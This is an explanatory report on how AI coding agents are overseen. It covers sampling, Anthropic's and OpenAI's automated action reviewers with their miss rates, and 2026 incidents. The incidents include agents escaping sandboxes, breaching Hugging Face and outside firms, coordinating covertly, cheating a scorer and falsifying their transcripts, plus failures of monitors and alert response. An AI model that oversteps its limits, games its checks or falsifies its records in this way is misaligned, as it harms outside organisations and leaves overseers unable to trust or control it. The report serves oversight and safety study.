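In an organisation with 1,000 sessions a day, a 1% sample is 10 sessions and a 5% sample is 50. If reading a session takes 15 minutes, these samples take 2.5 and 12.5 hours a day to read. If an agent deletes a shared branch in one of the 1,000 sessions, even a perfect reader with the 5% sample would miss it 19 times out of 20. To have a 95% chance of finding the deletion after it has happened, the organisation would have to read 950 sessions, which would take almost 240 hours.

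Sampling is much better at catching repeated behaviour than a single action. Suppose agents use other people's access tokens in ten of their 1,000 daily sessions. If the organisation checks a random 5% of sessions, with reviewers who miss nothing, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one case on the first day and a 92% chance by the end of the fifth. With a 1% sample, it takes 30 days to reach 95%. Even after a month, finding one case is enough to reveal the pattern and let the organisation prevent later cases.

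A less reliable reader mostly takes longer to find a problem. With the 5% sample, a perfect reader has a 95% chance of finding the token habit within six days. For the same chance, a reader who recognises half of the cases needs 12 days, and one who recognises 17%, like Anthropic's testers early in a session, needs about five weeks.

These times assume that the reader has a separate chance of recognising each case. In practice, a reader who doesn't know that agents shouldn't borrow tokens will overlook every case. If only half of the readers know this rule and the organisation assigns one reader to the whole sample, it has about a 50% chance of missing the habit, however large the sample is. A second reader with different knowledge might catch it.

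Reviewers can also find nothing wrong in a sample when bad sessions are fairly common. Suppose a reader who never misses a bad session checks 50 sessions a day for 20 days and finds none among the 1,000. If 0.3% of sessions were bad, this would still happen about 5% of the time, since $0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$. An organisation that runs 1,000 sessions a day therefore can't confidently rule out three bad ones a day, or six if its reader recognises only half of them.

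## Automated reviewers that check actions before people do

A company that can't find enough reviewers can have a model answer most permission requests. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced such a reviewer for their coding agents in spring 2026. Anthropic has described the design and errors of its version, Claude Code's auto mode, in more detail than OpenAI has.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic sorts an agent's actions into three tiers.

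1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run at once. So do actions that the user's own permission rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control.
3. Everything else goes to the automated reviewer, a second Claude model. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

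Auto mode suspends permission rules that would let arbitrary code run, such as a blanket permission for Python, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the reviewer. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend is bound to be incomplete.

The reviewer works from fixed instructions and three lists that an organisation can edit: the systems it trusts, the kinds of action to block, and the exceptions. In March 2026 the standard block list had more than twenty kinds of action, including mass deletion of cloud storage, switching off logging and deploying to production. The reviewer's instructions are to judge an action by what it would do, regardless of how the agent words the command. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer evaluates the script.

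The reviewer must also decide whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The reviewer should therefore block the branch deletion, since the user's request was too vague to cover it. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

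Anthropic has since divided the blocked actions into two classes. The reviewer should never allow an action in the first class, even if the user asks for it. By default, this class covers sending private data outside the organisation. The reviewer allows an action in the second class if the user's message describes that exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

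The reviewer works in two stages to save time and money. In the first, it answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass. If it flags one, it reads the same material again in the second stage and reasons step by step before deciding.

### Why the reviewer doesn't read the agent's explanations

Anthropic's automated reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything the agent wrote about its actions, because an agent can make persuasive excuses, such as claiming that the user implicitly approved a deletion.

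Anthropic also removes tool results from the reviewer's input, but does so to defend against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. The hidden instructions can't directly influence the reviewer because it never reads the page or file. The agent does read them, so a separate program scans incoming content and warns the agent about anything that looks like an attempt to redirect it.

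Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. When it also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it caught less overreach, possibly because the longer record exposed it to more of the agent's own framing. When it received only the tool calls, it caught the most overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Without the tool results, the reviewer can't tell whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" looked up that ID or invented it, if the user never mentioned it. Anthropic has since restored a little of the missing context. According to its *Choose a permission mode*, the software now checks for unsaved work before a command that might discard it, and passes the result to the reviewer.

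This reviewer doesn't rely on a model's written reasoning, so it works equally well when that reasoning becomes less informative, which OpenAI reported happening with GPT-6 Astra. But it would miss a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action, which someone reading the reasoning might notice. Anthropic treats checking actions and reading reasoning as complementary.

When one agent delegates a task to another, its instruction replaces the user's message in the second agent's session, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. The reviewer therefore also examines the task before the second agent starts, while the user's original request is still visible. It examines the second agent's actions again at the end, but by then it can only attach a warning to the results.

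### When a person gets control back

A refusal doesn't normally stop the session. The agent is told that the reviewer blocked the action and that it should look for a safer way, not work around the block, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action in question, auto mode resumes.

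By then the user may not have looked at the session for an hour, but has to judge an action on which the agent and the reviewer disagree. In March, Claude Code ended the run at the limit if a script had started the agent and nobody was there to ask. Anthropic's later documentation says that in these runs the action stays blocked but the agent carries on working, so reaching the limit no longer returns control to a person.

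Users can reserve decisions for themselves. A rule that requires a prompt for a certain command applies before the reviewer checks it. A user can also write "don't push" in the conversation, and the reviewer will block pushes until the user lifts the ban. However, Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and the ban can be lost along with the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a permanent rule for any restriction that must hold.

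### The tests of March 2026

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions.

| Test set | What the percentages measure | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Overreach let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Leaks let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

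The second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of the real overreach that the first stage had caught. Without the second stage, auto mode would hardly be usable, because a session of 300 calls would produce about 25 false alarms and exceed the limit of twenty blocks. OpenAI accepted a similar trade-off in a code-review model, letting it find somewhat fewer problems because users bypass a system that is slow or noisy.

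The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 cases. With a sample this small, the true miss rate for this kind of overreach could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. (The first stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 cases, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs.) The set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to notice and label it.

The result probably overstates how well the reviewer performs. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which a model may also find harder to detect. Anthropic also used the same cases to tune the first stage and compare the designs, so the reviewer might well do worse on new cases.

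The 5.7% figure is more precise because it comes from 1,000 attempts, but Anthropic generated those attempts for the test. They show how the reviewer handles data leaks, many of them disguised, not how it handles an agent that goes too far while trying to help.

### Danger recognised, consent misread

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes) but hadn't mentioned overwriting the branch's history. In other misses, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that single approval as a standing one.

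Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. A stricter reading of consent would block more of what users want, since people rarely spell out every step of a request. A longer list of dangerous commands wouldn't help either, because the reviewer already classified these as dangerous. The user can help by naming the action and its target. For example, "Delete my local branches that are already merged" is much less ambiguous than "clean up old branches".

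### Evidence since the launch

In the flagged sessions from May and June 2026, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison is open to doubt because users chose their own mode and because a model judged how explicitly they had asked for each harmful action. Auto mode's reviewer tends to get that same judgment wrong. If the grading model also reads consent too broadly, it will have counted some of the reviewer's misses as requested actions and left them out of the 2.4%. It could make the same mistake with manually approved sessions, but auto mode's misses are more likely to be actions that a model would mistake for requested ones. Human graders could check a sample for this error.

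Anthropic also worked for two weeks with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that got past the reviewer. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public, and Apollo retested it on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

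The miss rate across the shared and withheld attacks combined fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic gives no separate miss rate for the withheld attacks, so part of this fall could come from attacks it had already seen. But if the old version had also missed 12% of the withheld attacks, the changes would have cut that to about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic doesn't report whether the stricter reviewer raised more false alarms. It warns that the 7% applies to deliberate attacks and isn't an estimate for ordinary work.

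### From preview to default

Auto mode launched in March as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the reviewer might allow some risky actions, and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen another default. Anthropic's later documentation no longer lists isolation as a requirement, only as an additional defence.

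Enterprise and API customers at first had to switch on auto mode themselves. On 28 September, Aleinikov (2026) wrote in *Claude Code Modes Compared* that auto mode had been the default since version 2.1.283. Subscribers on the cheaper plans had had that default since version 2.1.228, so version 2.1.283 probably extended it to other customers. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before doing the same for their organisations. This change brings automated review to many people who don't write code and may never have seen a shell command.

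### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex relies more on its sandbox, and the agent must ask before doing anything outside it. Auto-review sends those requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. In the snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues reported, the second agent refused seven of 720 requests, and the first agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real internal requests, higher than the 97% approval rate of Claude Code's human users. But in OpenAI's tests it refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run hostile code or send out data. The refusal rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when the tests also counted deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of these extra misses weren't serious enough to block.

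The 90.3% corresponds to a miss rate of about 10%, compared with 17% for auto mode, but the figures aren't directly comparable because OpenAI tested synthetic cases and Anthropic tested real ones.

The two companies disagree about what a reviewer should read. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that reads the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and the tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, without changing anything. Such a reviewer could find out where "job abc123" came from. But it also reads the agent's arguments and any hostile text in tool results, which Anthropic's design keeps out.

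| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, edits inside the project, actions the user's rules allow | Whatever the sandbox and the user's rules allow |
| Agent's visible messages | Removed | Included |
| Tool results | Removed | Included |
| Stops after | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

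If the reviewer refuses an action, a Codex user can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer then checks the retry, taking the user's approval into account, and can still refuse if the policy forbids such exceptions.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on 72 prompt injection scenarios, running each ten times. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With all such checks off, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop, while Auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The results reflect the agents' own resistance much more than the quality of their reviewers, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time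 Anthropic published them.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, and that their own testers sometimes misled it. They also say it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model's request may look harmless.

### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

Both reviewers judge one action at a time, though they receive some earlier context. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that this became inadequate for a model that works by itself for hours or days, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only in the company's Slack chat, but the model also found benchmark instructions that asked for results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one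 spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that checks the entire sequence of actions as it grows for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the record and decides whether to continue. The user then answers one question about the whole session instead of hundreds about single commands. This is closer to approving a plan, and users reject plans far more often than commands. However, the user may have to read hours of activity before deciding. Someone also has to act on the alerts, which OpenAI did not always do in 2026.

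To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, but gives no figures. The model didn't always misbehave again in the replays, which makes the result harder to interpret. OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity, including a command that would have stopped every process the agent was allowed to stop on its machine but timed out before it ran. The rating of that command is lenient if severity depends on what the agent tried to do.

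OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The first version of the safeguards interrupted people too often, so the company has been adjusting them, much as Anthropic added a second stage to reduce false alarms.

### The dispute over models reviewing models

Critics point out that automated reviewers still let some harmful actions through. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his blog in August 2026 that auto mode is a better solution than constant prompts, but that it still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with testers. He would rather run agents without access to any data or tools that could cause harm. The amount of harm also depends on how many actions agents take. The testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, about eight times as many as auto mode. If a company used the time it saved to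 run eight times as many actions, and the same share were harmful, about as much harm would get through as when people did the checking.

Defenders of automated review compare it with what people do without it. Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for users who had bypassed the permission checks, and for them every blocked action is a gain. But making auto mode the default also switches careful users who had never chosen a mode to it, unless they switch back.

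A second worry is that a model will make the same mistakes as the model it reviews. Claude Code's reviewer is normally Claude Sonnet 5, so one company trained both it and the agent. Agents often overreach because they misread the user's request as covering the action, and when the reviewer lets such an action through, it has typically made the same mistake. But a vague request could also mislead two unrelated models, or two people. Anthropic's testers did worst on the commands that auto mode also missed, so a human reviewer isn't a fully independent check either. The tests described here didn't have reviewers from several developers judge the same actions, which would show how much the shared training matters.

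The reasons for a decision are also hard to see. According to Anthropic's documentation, in most sessions the agent receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", but users can open a list of recent refusals. Anthropic says a refusal may include the name of the rule behind it, such as "Production Deploy", and users can then print the rule's full wording. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy and returns a rationale for each decision.

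These explanations are most useful when the reviewer has blocked something harmless. A harmful action that it allowed doesn't appear among the refusals. If auto mode's first stage allowed the action, it produced only a one-word answer, with no reasoning to record. An investigator could run the reviewer again on the same record, but it might give a different answer, and the investigator still wouldn't know why it gave the first one.

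Both companies measured their own products and had a commercial reason to want good results. Anthropic commissioned the comparison by Trajectory Labs and published Apollo's results, and OpenAI graded the severity of its own monitor's misses. Willison asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. But the companies hold usage data that outsiders lack, and they published some unflattering figures, including the 17%. Auto-review's code is also public, so outsiders can test it on their own cases.

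The last objection is that the people who remain responsible have fewer occasions to check what the agent does. Auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, although a question about "old branches" would have prevented the deletion. At Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, according to Anthropic. In the rest, the reviewer gave the user no reason to look at any action. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished code in the morning. They can judge the code then, but any deletion or upload during the night has already happened.

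Supporters of automated reviewers reply that they take away little human attention, because most people were approving prompts without reading them, and that reviewing finished work is a better use of people's time. They may be right about the average user, but a person who sees three prompts a month gets little practice at judging them. In Yan's experiment, people who received only the doubtful requests judged them no better than people who received every request.

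## Incidents in 2026 where records or alerts existed and the response came late

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. Both companies had records of the agents' actions. OpenAI's staff had also seen some of the behaviour and received alerts weeks before the break-in, but let the tests continue. Anthropic's staff found the intrusions only when they searched stored records, the oldest of which dated from April.

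### OpenAI's warnings from May to July

In May, agents in some of OpenAI's training runs began leaving one another messages in Artifactory, a shared program for installing software packages. Some also used it to reach the internet. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately and offline. The same behaviour reappeared in tests with ExploitGym, a set of problems that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in those tests compromised part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

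OpenAI dated the events in a technical report on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message to other agents | OpenAI reports no reaction |
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Agents scan the internal research network | A monitoring tool alerts on-call staff, who investigate and advise that the test needn't stop |
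| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity makes Artifactory unavailable | After an alert, responders find that agents have administrator control, take Artifactory offline and rebuild it |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents reach the internet again | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the attack and shuts the agents out |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
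| 19 July | Agents make unusual identity-related calls inside OpenAI | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, which begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face and connects the two incidents |

OpenAI doesn't name the team that noticed the agents in late May, or say whether it told anyone.

On 27 June, the on-call staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way to move through the network. They still advised that the test could continue. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice or say who made the final decision. Tracing the alert to a hacking test may have made it seem harmless, because people expect such a test to produce activity that looks like hacking. The staff apparently didn't discover that agents had gained administrator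 control of Artifactory the day before.

Responders found that out on 5 July, after the outage. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. One team had seen the board in May, and on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. Either group could have told them that agents had been misusing Artifactory for weeks, which would have made the outage look less like an isolated software problem.

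The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI mentions no further alert until 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face was over. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to warn the researchers running the test. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it did not run them on these tests.

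The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37, about five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. They also gained administrator control of a research cluster that afternoon.

Responders did not connect the incident with Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack there had ended. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found. Without Hugging Face's own investigation of the attack, OpenAI would have had much less to compare its evidence with.

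In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the statement left out the sighting in May and the alert in June. OpenAI discussed both in two documents published on 26 August. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the accompanying article that they "should have".

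### A weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had more success with its own alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using a language model to separate real problems from the daily noise in security signals. Several signals together revealed the compromise.

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to OpenAI's timeline. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, in which the last recovered action took place about 46 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July.

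Hugging Face doesn't say in its disclosure when its software first flagged the attack or when a person saw the alert. It says it has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that an alert may have waited over the weekend. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends, but OpenAI doesn't say whether fewer people were on duty.

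### Anthropic's search of 141,006 stored runs

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. It stopped all such tests the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. It notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the company whose test environments were involved, on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

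Anthropic had told Claude in the instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the access was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Six runs led to intrusions.

| Model | Runs | Effect on outsiders | What the agent's written reasoning showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Agents took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's production data | The agent recognised in every run that the system was real, but continued |
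| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A malicious software package ran on 15 real systems, one of which led to a company's credentials | The agent considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
| Internal test model | 1 | The agent compromised one company's application | The agent concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, looking for evidence that Claude had done so in environments that should have been sealed. It found three incidents, all within two days. People can't have read every transcript in that time, because even one minute per run would have taken 2,350 hours. Software or models must have narrowed the search. Anthropic doesn't say what software it used, how many transcripts people read or how many intrusions the search might have missed, so the true number of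 incidents could be higher.

Routine sampling would probably have missed most of these intrusions, which occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 5% of the runs without error, it would have had a 74% chance of missing all six. Anthropic's search did better because it knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for.

This is a good argument for keeping logs even when nobody can read them at the time. In July, Anthropic could ask whether supposedly sealed tests that had finished months before had reached real companies, a question nobody there was asking in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions, so without the transcripts they might never have found out.

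But several intrusions could also have been discovered much earlier. Anthropic concedes that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network records more thoroughly. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real, and a monitor that looked for such remarks might have caught them.

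The fastest outside response came from PyPI, the public registry to which Mythos 5 had uploaded its package. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour. This limited the damage, but apparently nobody at Anthropic heard about the removal. The test model did better by stopping than it would have by continuing, but it also left only a transcript, which nobody read until July. An agent that recognises it has broken into a real system should probably alert someone as well as stop.

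### Unread records and misjudged alerts

Reviewers failed at different steps in these incidents, and the remedies differ accordingly.

| Episode | Did anyone notice? | Did they understand it? | What did they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late May | Yes, an internal team | Unclear | Unknown |
| OpenAI, 27 June | Yes, on-call staff | Partly | Investigated, then let the test continue |
| OpenAI, 5 July | Yes, responders | Partly | Repaired Artifactory and resumed testing |
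| OpenAI, 8–18 July | No | – | Nothing |
| OpenAI, 19 July | Yes, responders | Yes, within a day | Stopped the tests |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Yes, after a delay of unknown length | Yes | Shut the agents out |
| Anthropic, April to 23 July | No | – | Nothing |

More monitoring would have helped at Anthropic, because its records had gone unread rather than been read and dismissed. OpenAI also had unread records between 8 and 18 July, when it wasn't running its monitors of written reasoning on the tests.

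The response to the 27 June alert was a different kind of failure. The tool worked, and the staff investigated the alert and correctly identified its source. A second alert about the same activity might have led to the same decision. The staff needed a clearer rule about which behaviour is unacceptable even in a hacking test, and a way to learn what another team had seen a month earlier.

No published evidence shows that alert fatigue caused the decision. OpenAI doesn't report how many alerts its on-call staff received, how many were false or how long they had been working. The staff also investigated the alert instead of dismissing it. They may still have been too ready to accept an innocent explanation after many harmless alerts from earlier tests. That would fit the research on rare targets, but it is only an inference.

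Volume is a more obvious problem at Anthropic, since no team could read 141,006 transcripts by hand, but Anthropic doesn't say that its staff tried to keep up and fell behind. A company can also leave records unread because it trusts its sandbox. Anthropic believed these tests had no internet access, and OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the attack.

### Reconstructing the attack from the logs

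OpenAI and Hugging Face could work out in detail what had happened because they had kept so many records. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters. Many of the actions came from logs in a sandbox the agents had used, and Hugging Face compared these with its own platform's logs. Language models did the first analysis in hours rather than the days Hugging Face would normally have expected.

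Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this work, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. That also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

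OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

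Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Their analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI added a larger set of all the transcripts in which agents had used the main message board.

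To check how complete the new set of transcripts was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those. OpenAI retrieved exact times for only 20 tool calls, which the investigators used to test their reconstruction.

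The agents' reasoning, which was recorded but unread, showed more than a list of commands could have. Many agents recognised the attack as outside their task but joined anyway, some because they wanted information about the scorer and many because they were generally inclined to help the other agents. A few declined to take part. OpenAI likewise found the agents "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the scorer.

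The records weren't entirely trustworthy because the agents had developed ways to alter their transcripts. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts to check for cheating. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent made the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this technique but acknowledge that they could have missed more careful uses. This is a real example of the kind of falsified records that Dai and colleagues created on purpose.

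OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring, stating that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the final logs its graders and monitors receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI's monitors receive a different record from the one given to the investigators. The documents don't settle whether they do, and the answer matters a great deal for any monitor that relies on tool calls.

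The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had powered about 5% of the agents involved. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description, the first analysis didn't clearly state that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have exaggerated the concern.

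The investigators thought the work would have been impossible in six days without models, and they are probably right. But they acknowledge that the result is less certain than that of an ordinary investigation of a smaller incident. They also did not examine why OpenAI's staff responded as they did, because OpenAI's investigation and safeguards were outside the agreed scope. The public account of the decision on 27 June therefore comes only from OpenAI.

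Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. Hugging Face chief executive Clem Delangue wants the law to require companies to publish records of what engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents.

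### What OpenAI's reviewers would have caught

OpenAI didn't use Auto-review, its automated reviewer, in the ExploitGym tests. It later ran Auto-review on some of the transcripts and reported, as a preliminary result, that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. OpenAI doesn't give the percentage, the number of transcripts tested, or how often the reviewer flagged harmless actions. The rate of false flags is important here because agents in this test are supposed to attack software.

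OpenAI says that if the August version of its monitors of written reasoning had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But by August, OpenAI had used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitoring, specifically to catch more of the behaviour seen in this incident, so the monitor would presumably do worse on new kinds of behaviour.

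Paging the staff would also have helped only if they had responded differently than they did on 27 June. More than a day would have been plenty of time to stop the tests, but the staff could also have concluded that this was just ExploitGym again.

### New rules for responding to alerts

OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of these severe alerts is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

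In June, the test continued because nobody judged the activity serious enough to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, staff must show that an alert is false to keep a test running. If the rule had covered the alert of 19 July, responders would have had to pause the tests by about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets.

The rule might not have changed the decision on 27 June. The alert that day was correct, because agents were scanning the network, but staff may treat an alert as false once they believe they have explained it. OpenAI is therefore also writing a list of behaviours that must be escalated, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which had occurred by 27 June. It also plans to specify which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a test.

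OpenAI hasn't published a false-alarm rate for the monitors. If most severe alerts are false, alert fatigue could weaken the rule, or staff may take every alert seriously and pause a lot of legitimate research. OpenAI plans to add decoys that reveal intruders and automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. The probes could also serve as seeded tests of the staff if OpenAI measured how people respond to them.

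OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or evaluation. For Astra-class models, the requirement covers every use with tools. It would have covered the July tests, which went unmonitored, but GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative than Sol's.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also paused reinforcement-learning training (training by trial and error) for models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, but its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August.

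Anthropic promised to expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts, improve its tools for investigating them and check its vendors more rigorously. It also began talks with METR about an independent review with access to all the transcripts. Its article of 30 July sets no deadline for responding to an alert. That may be reasonable, since the company's problem was that nobody had looked, but once the monitors are running, someone will have to decide how to respond to their alerts.

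In August, OpenAI was still building software to end a test automatically if paged staff didn't respond within a short time, and tools to halt every test of a certain kind at once. The clean-up in July showed why it needs them. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack, but it then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

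## Who answers for an agent's actions

Investigators can use OpenAI's records to trace what about 1,200 agents did in July 2026, but OpenAI didn't state in its published account who made the final decision on 27 June to let the test continue. A log can show which agent acted and who approved the action. Courts, regulators and employers decide who should answer for it, and they can hold different people responsible based on the same record.

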